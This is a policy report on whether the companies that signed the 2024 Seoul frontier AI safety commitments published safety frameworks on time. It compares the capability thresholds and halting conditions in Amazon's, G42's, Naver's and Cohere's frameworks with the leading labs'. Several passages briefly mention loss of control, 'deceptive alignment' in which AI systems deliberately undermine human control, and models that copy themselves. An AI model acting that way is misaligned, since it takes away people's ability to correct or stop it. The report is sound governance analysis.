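# Whether the smaller signatories of the 2024 Seoul AI safety commitments kept their promise

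## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge that sixteen AI companies made to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Four more companies joined in February 2025. Every signatory promised to develop its most advanced models responsibly and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The first sixteen had a little under nine months to do so. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. These include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop.

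Before the first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the British government had already encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, as it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The Seoul commitments added a deadline and a list of what the documents had to contain.

### The frameworks that already existed

Three companies had such documents before anyone signed in Seoul. The idea owes much to METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that developers state in advance which abilities they could handle safely with their current protections, and pause when a model exceeded those limits. Anthropic (2023) took METR's advice while drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's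 page came out. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the American biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens, and placed Anthropic's current model at level 2. It also committed the company to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded what its security could handle. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or lower to be released, and high or lower to be developed further. Google DeepMind dates its *Frontier Safety Framework* to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The framework set "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every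 sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with model size, data and better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning.

The companies' frameworks use different terms but work in much the same way. A company names a dangerous ability and sets a capability threshold, the level at which ordinary precautions stop being enough. Companies often define the threshold by uplift, meaning how much more harm someone could do with the model than with other available tools. The company then tests its models early enough to leave a margin. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, including filters, refusal training, and tighter security around the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals out again. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company stops work, though Google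 DeepMind's framework also allows "additional protocols" instead, such as more precise tests. A board or an advisory group oversees the process. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks and divides this common template into nine elements: thresholds, weight security, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, accountability, and a procedure for updates.

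### The eight paragraphs

Most of the pledge will be familiar to anyone who knows the three frameworks. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The companies promise to manage risk (I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI), and be open about it (VII and VIII).

| Paragraph | What the companies promised | What softens it |
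|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before release | Assessment before and during training, and use of outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and check whether a model has crossed them or is close | Companies "should" take outside input on the thresholds, from home governments "as appropriate" |
| III | State how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds | Nothing |
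| IV | Set out explicit steps for a model that reaches a threshold, and do not develop or deploy it if safeguards cannot keep the risk below | Nothing, but the company judges the risk itself |
| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this | No amount or measure |
| VI | Adhere to I–V, and assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | No test of what is sufficient |
| VII | Be open with the public about how they carry out I–VI | An exemption for details that would raise risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
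| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in judging the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | The words "if at all" |

Paragraphs II to IV contain the most important commitments. Suppose a company finds, while testing a model before release, that it can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. Under paragraph II, the company should already have written down how much help of that kind is intolerable, with an example and an explanation of how it chose the line. Under paragraph III, it should have said which safeguards it would use. Under paragraph IV, it applies them, assesses the remaining risk, and goes ahead only if that risk is below the line. If it can't reduce the risk enough, the company has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the most demanding promise in the text, and it isn't qualified by "as appropriate".

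The weak point is that each company judges its own risk. It may proceed "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is below a threshold the company itself set. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that developers set their own thresholds because no universal standard exists for an acceptable level of risk. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. One condition limits this choice, which is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A company that promised only to avoid unacceptable harm, without saying how anyone would recognise it, would fall short of paragraph II even if the promise was sincere.

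The transparency duties are looser. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that it involves no outsiders. Paragraph VII does require disclosure, but it contains an exemption, which Computer Weekly highlighted in *AI Seoul Summit*, its report on the signing. The company again weighs its secrets against the public benefit, although it should still share what it withholds with trusted bodies such as its home government, "as appropriate". The exemption can plausibly cover the details of a test for bioweapons knowledge, but it is hard to see how it could cover the existence of a framework or the name of the committee that runs it.

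Alongside the numbered paragraphs, the companies affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights, and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish the change and their reasons.

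A signatory that modelled its document on the leading labs' frameworks at the start of 2025 was copying versions that at least two of those labs have since replaced. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a second version in April 2025. Under it, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. METR's original proposal also had an exception for dangerous rivals, but a developer using it would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic released a substantially different third version of its policy on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute where Alaga and colleagues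 also worked.) The new version centres on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The pledge came with no inspector and no penalty. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". There was some reason for doubt. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their systems before release, but Computer Weekly cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to provide access. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. METR had written much the same about voluntary commitments in general the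 year before. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, expected the pledge to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That is a modest aim, but outsiders can at least check whether each company published what it promised by the deadline.

### Who has a frontier model

All the duties about models apply only to frontier AI, defined as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can handle many different kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The wording is adapted from a discussion paper that the UK government prepared for the Bletchley summit. The paper's definition mentioned models but not systems, and it set the threshold at "today's most advanced models". The Seoul definition omits "today's", so the threshold is most naturally read as rising whenever somebody builds a better model. A company whose models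 trail the best by a year can therefore say that it has no frontier model, even after its models overtake everything that existed when it signed.

That argument has some force for the duties about models, since a company with no frontier model has nothing to assess under paragraph I. It is much weaker for the duty to publish. According to the government's press release, all sixteen companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", with no exception for those behind the frontier, and a company that thought itself outside the definition had little reason to sign. Such a company could reasonably have published a short document stating how it would notice that its models were nearing the frontier and what it would do then. METR anticipated this case in 2023, when it offered guidance on "much simpler" policies for developers who were not pushing the frontier.

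### The signatories

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the UK government added four more organisations to the list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. These four had only three days to meet the deadline, although Magic had already published a framework the previous summer.

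The leading labs are a poor test of whether the pledge changed anything, since all three had frameworks before they signed. The better test is a company that had to start from nothing. Meta, Microsoft and xAI were in that position, and so were five signatories that attracted less attention as developers of frontier AI:

- Amazon, the American retail and cloud-computing company. It is "smaller" only in its prominence in frontier AI safety.
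- G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi.
- Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells language models to businesses.
- Naver, the South Korean internet company best known for its search engine.
- Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models and the only Chinese company among the first sixteen.

These five companies cover most of the ways a signatory could respond. Amazon and G42 built on the common template, while Naver and Cohere wrote frameworks around their own products. Zhipu AI still had no framework in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents. Each company also has a different home government, which matters because the pledge leaves so much to "home governments as appropriate".

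Their statements in the press release already differed in emphasis. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, agreed that companies should be transparent about how they manage the risks of frontier models. Kiril Evtimov of G42 spoke of "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Zhipu AI's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called it "imperative" to prioritise robust safety measures, but did not mention publishing anything. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, was pleased that attention had turned to "the most pressing concerns", and listed misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. Those are ordinary problems for a firm that sells software to businesses, whereas the leading labs had written their frameworks to prevent catastrophes.

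### Four questions

Whether a signatory kept its promise comes down to four questions, and a company can do well on one and badly on the next.

1. Did it publish a safety framework? A general account of responsible AI isn't one. METR keeps IBM off its list of published frameworks because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices.
2. Did it publish on time, which for the first sixteen means before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025?
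3. Does the document contain what the company promised? The parts that matter most are thresholds that somebody could test, and the undertaking in paragraph IV to stop if safeguards fail.
4. Is there public evidence that the company applied it? The best evidence would be test results for a named model, set against the company's own thresholds and published when the model came out.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer from outside the company. Paragraph VII lets a company withhold some details, so one that says nothing may still have run the tests. But the same paragraph also obliges the company to be open about how it carries out the other commitments, and a signatory that keeps releasing frontier models without saying anything about its thresholds is not meeting that obligation.

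## Which companies published by the Paris summit

Seven of the sixteen original signatories had certainly published a safety framework by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, and Amazon probably had too. Three of the seven were the leading labs. By March, ten of the original signatories had published one, or twelve companies including the late joiners Magic and NVIDIA. Most later accounts use the figure of twelve, which correctly counts the frameworks that existed that spring but overstates how many companies met the deadline.

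The table lists all twenty signatories, with the earliest publishers first. An asterisk marks the four that joined on 7 February 2025. The last column gives the date each company was last checked for a framework.

| Company | Document | First published | Out before 10 February 2025? | Latest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Yes | November 2026 |
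| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | Yes | June 2026 |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Yes | June 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 | Yes | December 2025 |
| Magic* | AGI Readiness Policy | Summer 2024 | Yes | December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Yes | June 2026 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | About 6 February 2025 | Yes | December 2025 |
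| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Yes | March 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | Probably | December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 11 February 2025 | No, but out by the summit's last day | December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft by about 20 February 2025, final version August 2025 | Draft unclear, final version no | June 2026 |
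| NVIDIA* | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Unclear | December 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of its AI governance, not a safety framework | By March 2025 | No framework | December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework for on-device AI | By March 2025 | No framework for frontier models | December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | – | No | June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI | None | – | No | June 2026 |
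| Inflection AI | None | – | No | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | No | December 2025 |
| MiniMax* | None | – | No | December 2025 |
| 01.AI* | None | – | No | December 2025 |

Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* preserves a March 2026 copy of METR's index, which dates Meta's framework to 3 February and Microsoft's to 8 February, the Saturday before the summit. Amazon's date is less certain because the text of its framework doesn't include one. The file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which looks like a draft of 7 February and a final version of 9 February. If so, Amazon published on the Sunday before the summit at the earliest, and perhaps on the Monday it opened. In a later post about one of its models, *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety*, Amazon wrote only that it had published the framework "earlier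 this year".

xAI's case is murkier. The draft that METR linked to in March 2025 has 20 February in its file name, nine days after the summit ended. Companies do replace files, so an earlier copy may have gone up in time. Either way it was a draft, and xAI didn't release a final version until August. For NVIDIA the only firm point is that METR had its document by March. Its late signature would excuse a short delay, although NVIDIA chose when to sign.

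### Counting by different rules

How many companies kept the promise to publish depends on what one accepts as a framework and when one stops counting.

| Rule | Of the first sixteen | Of all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Out before the summit opened | 7, or 8 with Amazon | 8, or 9 with Amazon |
| Out by the summit's last day, 11 February (counting Amazon) | 9, or 10 if xAI's draft was out | 10, and up to 12 with xAI and NVIDIA |
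| Out by March 2025, drafts included | 10 | 12 |
| Out by March 2025, drafts excluded | 9 | 11 |
| Out by March 2025 with capability thresholds, drafts included | 8 | 9 |
| Out by March 2025 with capability thresholds, drafts excluded | 7 | 8 |
| Any document, including those from IBM and Samsung | 12 | 14 |

The top two rows differ mostly by a few days in publication date. The companies promised a framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", in the words of the UK and Republic of Korea governments, and Cohere published on the summit's second and final day. Whether that was late depends on how strictly one reads "by". A two-day difference hardly matters for safety when the policy is meant to last for years.

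Requiring thresholds makes a more important difference to the count, because the signatories promised them in paragraph II of the pledge. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, but not in those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Naver therefore no longer counts, although it published less than four weeks after signing and was the first of the original signatories to produce a new framework.

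xAI may not belong among the nine. METR still counted it in December 2025 because the final version of xAI's framework describes quantitative thresholds it "may utilize". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report that the final version removed the specific capability thresholds in the draft. They add that Grok 4, which xAI released the month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability. On their reading, the final version sets no real thresholds, so eight companies pass this test instead of nine.

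Based on METR's lists from March 2025, six companies have documents that include thresholds and the conditions for halting both development and deployment that paragraph IV calls for: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. All six published before the summit opened. G42 is the only one of the five smaller signatories examined here that meets these criteria. Amazon does not, because METR found conditions in its framework for halting deployment but not development.

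The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, also arrived at six. Its report, announced on 19 February 2025, found that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, which leaves six. These can't be the same six companies, because the report named Meta among the ten. A week before the summit, Meta had published thresholds and conditions for stopping. The Midas Project was judging whether companies had kept the whole promise, and reasonable people can disagree about how vague a threshold can be and still count as one.

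### Whether the deadline made a difference

Of the thirteen original signatories that started without a framework, Naver published first, in June 2024. None of the other twelve published one in the next seven and a half months. Then Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere all published theirs between 3 and 11 February 2025, and xAI had published a draft by about 20 February.

The summit deadline probably explains why the companies finished in the same week, since they had different products and home governments and little other reason to do so. Some of them may have planned to write such a policy anyway, in which case the summit changed only the timing. Amazon, at least, described its document as "consistent with" its endorsement of the commitments. By the following month, the other six of the thirteen companies had published nothing that METR counts as a safety framework.

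Of the five smaller signatories, Naver published almost eight months before the Paris summit opened, G42 about four days before, and Amazon within a day or so of the opening. Cohere published a day after the opening, and Zhipu AI published nothing.

### Twelve, six and two

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies, which they call "the Providers who fulfilled their commitments to publish safety frameworks". METR lists the same twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. xAI published in August, so "fulfilled" overstates its compliance if the deadline was part of the commitment. They also write in their abstract that all twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, but the leading labs had published before it.

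*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also gives a total of twelve as of May 2025, citing METR. Stelling and colleagues refer readers to METR for a list of the documents. The agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it goes back to METR's index. The index is easy to check, though, since it links to each document.

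Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that have not published despite their commitments, and METR gives the same names:

- Inflection AI, an American start-up.
- Mistral AI, the French developer.
- The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.
- Zhipu AI.
- MiniMax, a Chinese maker of multimodal models and character chatbots that, as MLex reported, has backing from Alibaba and Tencent.
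- 01.AI, which specialises in open-source language models. Kai-fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft, founded it.

All three Chinese signatories are on the list. Two of them joined late, so their missing the summit deadline is more excusable than their publishing nothing in the months afterwards.

These groups of twelve and six account for eighteen of the twenty companies. The other two, IBM and Samsung, each issued something. IBM published a post about its "AI safety and governance framework" on its corporate newsroom. Samsung posted an AI Safety Framework among its sustainability policies. According to METR, it covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or an appliance rather than in a data centre. Such models have to be small, so they are much less capable than frontier models.

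IBM's and Samsung's documents are borderline cases. In a footnote to its March 2025 report, METR calls them "similar documents in response to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", yet it left both off its list of twelve. That seems right for IBM, which describes how it already governs AI but not which model abilities it would refuse to release. Samsung has a better excuse if it intends to build only on-device models, but it could easily have added a page on what it would do if it trained something larger. Both companies still did more than the six that issued nothing, and a table with only "published" and "not published" hides that difference.

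### Changes up to December 2026

METR's count was still twelve in December 2025. The only change to the list since March was that xAI's document was no longer called a "draft". Companies that already had frameworks kept revising them. For instance, METR's *Published company policies* listed Anthropic's framework at version 3.4 in November 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, records that two of the non-publishers, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the commitments and still have not published a framework. Mistral may have written one that the public can't see. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, but doing so would not meet a promise to publish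 one.

The Zhipu AI entry conflicts with an earlier one. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded the company's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR's index did not include it the following month, and the institute's 2026 edition states that the company "has no published framework". The most likely explanation is a mistake in the 2025 entry, perhaps because the institute mistook the company's description of its internal work for a published policy. Zhipu AI may instead have posted a framework and withdrawn it, but neither METR nor the institute's 2026 edition mentions that.

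The record for Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI is older, and the latest dated check is METR's list of December 2025. Stelling and colleagues still listed all four as non-publishers in a revision that mentions events of February 2026, but they may have carried that footnote over from an earlier version. One of the four could have published a first framework later in 2026, which would change its row in the table, but it would still have missed the Paris summit by more than a year.

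### How governments treated the deadline

The pledge had no inspector, and the official record shows little sign that either host government checked who had published. The web page on which the UK and Republic of Korea governments published the commitments has only two entries in its update history, one for the original publication and one for the addition of four organisations on 7 February 2025. The British government added them while most of the original signatories had yet to publish a framework. Of those signatories, only Naver, Meta, G42 and the three leading labs had frameworks dated before that day.

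MLex reported the additions that day and noted that signatories were expected to share their work before the summit began on the Monday. It asked the British technology ministry for comment and got no response. The number of publications that week is equally consistent with officials pressing the late companies in private and with the companies acting on their own because the summit was near.

On 7 February the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched a separate official tool through which developers report on their safety practices under the G7's code of conduct. MLex named OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google among the companies behind it. All five either had a framework by then or had one within days, so the tool did little to expose the companies without one. Reporting was also voluntary. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral had submitted nothing by June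 2026, and Zhipu AI is based outside the G7.

Nonprofits did the public checking. The Midas Project graded all sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, and its press release named Mistral, Meta and xAI as having fallen short. METR's index lists each signatory that has yet to publish. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also used a civil society tracker when it covered the deadline in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project's programme manager, Jimmy Pham, argued that governments also had "a critical role" in making sure companies didn't profit from promises they failed to keep.

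## How closely the documents followed the leading labs' frameworks

Amazon and G42 kept the structure of the leading labs' frameworks but reworded the text. Both documents contain nearly every part of the common template, although some of the new wording is looser. Naver and Cohere, which signed the same pledge, kept much less of the template. METR advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind before advising Amazon and G42, which probably explains the similarities between their frameworks more than copying does.

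The capability thresholds are the best place to compare the texts. Most are only a sentence or two long, and changing a few words can determine whether a company has to act.

### Biological and related weapons

A threshold for dangerous help has four parts: who receives the help, what it lets them do, how well it has to work, and which other tools it is compared with.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had been in force since October when the Paris summit opened. OpenAI was still using its beta framework of December 2023. Google DeepMind released the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, about two days before G42 published and three days before the earlier of the two dates in Amazon's file name.

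These three companies and Amazon treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category, CBRN. G42 sets a threshold only for biological weapons. The OpenAI and G42 wording below comes from METR's March 2025 report, which reproduces passages from all twelve frameworks.

| Company | Who receives the help | What it lets them do | How well it has to work | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
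| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | It helps "significantly" | What they could find online in 2023, given funding and up to a year |
| OpenAI ("high" risk) | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or an expert | Create a CBRN threat, or a novel one in the expert's case | "Meaningfully improved assistance" for the novice | Not stated in the definition |
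| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Cause mass casualties, with help on scientific protocols that also have peaceful uses | A "substantial increase" in ability | Working without generative AI |
| Amazon | A "non-subject matter expert" | Produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | "Reliably", with "material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools, such as internet search |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology (for novel weapons, nobody in particular) | Develop a biological weapon, or design a novel and far more damaging one | Not stated | Not stated |

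Suppose a model can coach a biology student through making a known biological weapon, but the student still fails more often than not, and the model is only slightly more helpful than chatbots already on the market. Anthropic would compare the model with the internet of 2023 and might well decide that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's definition would probably cover it too. Amazon could reasonably conclude that the model falls short, both because the student can't produce the weapon "reliably" and because the gain over existing tools is slight. G42 attached neither condition, so on a plain reading its definition covers the model.

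Despite these differences, the frameworks agree on a good deal. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the frameworks of six member companies: Amazon, the three leading labs, Meta and Microsoft. It finds "slight variations on the same core" threshold, which is reached when a model gives people with little scientific training significantly more help towards a biological weapon than they could find elsewhere. The Forum had some reason to stress what its own members shared, but the table supports its finding. The brief does not cover G42, whose definition is similar but lacks the comparison with help available elsewhere.

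The Forum also acknowledged that the shared wording leaves a lot open. Its members agree fully only on the importance of low-skilled attackers. All of them qualify uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each developer has to judge for itself what that means. Amazon's "reliably" is less common. Among the six, the Forum found wording about reliable or consistent results only at Amazon and Meta. There is a fair argument for such wording, since a recipe that never works in a laboratory poses little threat, but it also raises the threshold for finding a model dangerous.

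The choice of baseline could matter more as models improve. Anthropic fixed its baseline at 2023, and Google DeepMind left generative AI out of its baseline. Amazon's baseline is whatever is publicly available at the time, so it changes. If rival chatbots count as "existing tools", each new model may add little to what the last one offered while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. The Forum warns of this "shifting goalpost", though it adds that a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run. Amazon's version usefully measures how much Amazon itself adds to the danger, but a company using it could release a very dangerous model without crossing its threshold if someone else had released one first.

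Part of Anthropic's threshold is an unpublished list of the specific CBRN abilities that would make it strengthen its safeguards. The company considers the list sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Forum. Another developer could copy Anthropic's published wording but would not have the list needed to apply it.

### Cyberattacks and automated AI research

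The thresholds for cyberattacks and for automated AI research vary more, and Amazon and G42 did not always set the weaker ones.

| Company | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold, only "ongoing assessment" | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or packing two years' normal growth in effective compute into one |
| OpenAI ("high" risk) | Developing high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carrying out such an operation from a detailed strategy | Completing open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement |
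| Google DeepMind | Drastically cutting the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations, or making high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper than with 2024 AI tools | Speeding up AI progress substantially, for example twofold; at a higher level, automating the whole research process at a competitive cost |
| Amazon | Material uplift that lets a "moderately skilled actor" find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Taking over entirely from human researchers in creating and deploying frontier models that pose severe risk |
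| G42 | Automating powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage | None |

Both companies went further on cyberattacks than Anthropic, which in February 2025 had not yet decided where to set a threshold. Amazon's threshold specifies an attacker (someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations), a task, and the same comparison with other public tools that Amazon uses for weapons. An evaluator could test whether a model meets this threshold by giving the model to one group of such people and withholding it from another.

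G42's threshold is much less specific. It specifies no attacker and no comparison, and "unsecured or secured targets" covers every target. The threshold therefore depends on "powerful" and "critical", which G42 would have to define before an evaluator could tell whether a model had crossed it.

For automated research, Amazon set a single threshold near the top of the scale, where the leading labs have at least two steps. A model that let the field make two years' progress in one would cross Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's lower one. It would cross Amazon's only if it had replaced human researchers altogether and the systems it built would themselves pose severe risk. Amazon also has no equivalent to Anthropic's early checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

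G42 has no threshold for automated research. Its press release announced thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and "autonomous decision-making risks". But its web summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation among potential future additions, and METR found only the biological and cyber thresholds in the full document.

Neither company set a threshold for loss of control. Google DeepMind's new version had a section on "deceptive alignment", its term for the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Google DeepMind called the section exploratory, and the other two companies could hardly have adapted it in the few days they had left. But OpenAI's category for model autonomy, which included models that can copy themselves and keep themselves running, had been available since 2023.

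### When work stops

Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold until it has adequate safeguards, but it makes no such promise about developing one. Paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge covers both development and deployment, so Amazon promised less than it had agreed to in the pledge.

It also promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI, which both set conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer about halting. The first version allowed extra protocols as an alternative, and by February 2025 the framework stated that a response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold.

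G42 made a firmer commitment than Google DeepMind. If it can't reach the required level of security, it "must" pause further development of the model's capabilities, and if it can't reach the required deployment safeguards, it must restrict deployment. Pausing development over poor security makes sense because thieves can steal a model that the company never releases, whereas weak filters are dangerous only once people can use the model.

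The gap in Amazon's promise is widest for automated research. Amazon would probably use a system that could do a laboratory's research internally before releasing it to customers, but its rule applies to public release. Amazon does commit to tightening security around a model that has crossed a threshold and to reporting the result to senior leadership. Those steps would reduce the chance of theft but would not stop Amazon from using the model to build a stronger one.

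### METR's nine elements

METR first described the common template in August 2024, using only the leading labs' frameworks. In its March 2025 report, METR looked for the template's nine elements in the nine newer documents. The table shows its findings for the four smaller signatories that published documents, alongside the corresponding Seoul commitments.

| Element | Did the Seoul text ask for it? | Amazon | G42 | Naver | Cohere |
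|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes, though it allowed other kinds of threshold | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deployment safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
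| Testing schedule | In part: stages of a model's life, but no intervals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procedure for updates | In part: companies must publish changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 8 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Only five of the twelve companies had all nine elements: the three leading labs, Microsoft and G42. Amazon lacked only the condition for halting development. Naver was about halfway down the scale, with a testing schedule and a condition for halting deployment but no capability thresholds. Cohere, which wrote mainly about risks to its business customers, tied with NVIDIA for last place. When METR repeated the exercise in December 2025, it also credited Cohere with deployment safeguards, raising its total to four. The other three totals stayed the same.

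METR's table records whether an element is present, so a thin version counts as much as a thorough one. G42's cyber threshold gets the same "yes" as Amazon's, though it is less detailed. G42 gives more detail than Amazon on tests that draw out a model's full abilities. It names prompt engineering, fine-tuning and the use of software tools, while METR's evidence for Amazon is a short passage promising "maximal capability evaluations". G42's total of nine shows that it addressed every heading, but shows little about how well it did so.

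The method also has a built-in bias, because METR derived its list from the leading labs' frameworks and the list can measure only how closely a document resembles them. For example, G42 says that it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, which is a sensible precaution, but it gets no extra credit for this. METR had also helped two of the four companies it was assessing, and those two scored highest. Readers can easily check for bias because METR prints the passages behind its entries.

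### How the template reached Amazon and G42

METR is the most visible link between the documents. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy "in the spirit of" METR's proposal. Google DeepMind thanked METR in both versions of its framework, and Amazon thanked it "for feedback during the development" of its own. G42 describes a larger role for METR, saying that it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". In the press release, it says the two "helped shape" its governance and its strategies for reducing risk. Stelling and colleagues later assessed all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit, including the one SaferAI had helped with. G42 also presented its framework as "building on industry best practices", in a passage that appears in The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025).

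On its index page, METR invites frontier developers to contact it for help writing a policy and links to two example frameworks, which it calls "illustrative only" and not recommendations.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is meant for companies whose models trail the best, which makes it the more relevant of the two for G42. It is a template with blanks for test scores and square brackets where the company should name a committee or an outside auditor. The company starts with cheap, standard tests of general ability and of a few dangerous skills. As long as its models score below set limits and it hasn't trained them specially on biological or chemical data, it treats them as safe with respect to catastrophic risk. Once a model exceeds a limit, stricter rules apply, including thorough tests, tighter security and conditions for halting development and deployment.

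G42's procedure is similar. G42 starts with preliminary tests and runs in-depth ones only if the preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous ability. It also presumes that a model is below a threshold if it scores worse than another organisation's model that evaluators have already found to be clearly below. METR's example allows a similar inference from another organisation's results.

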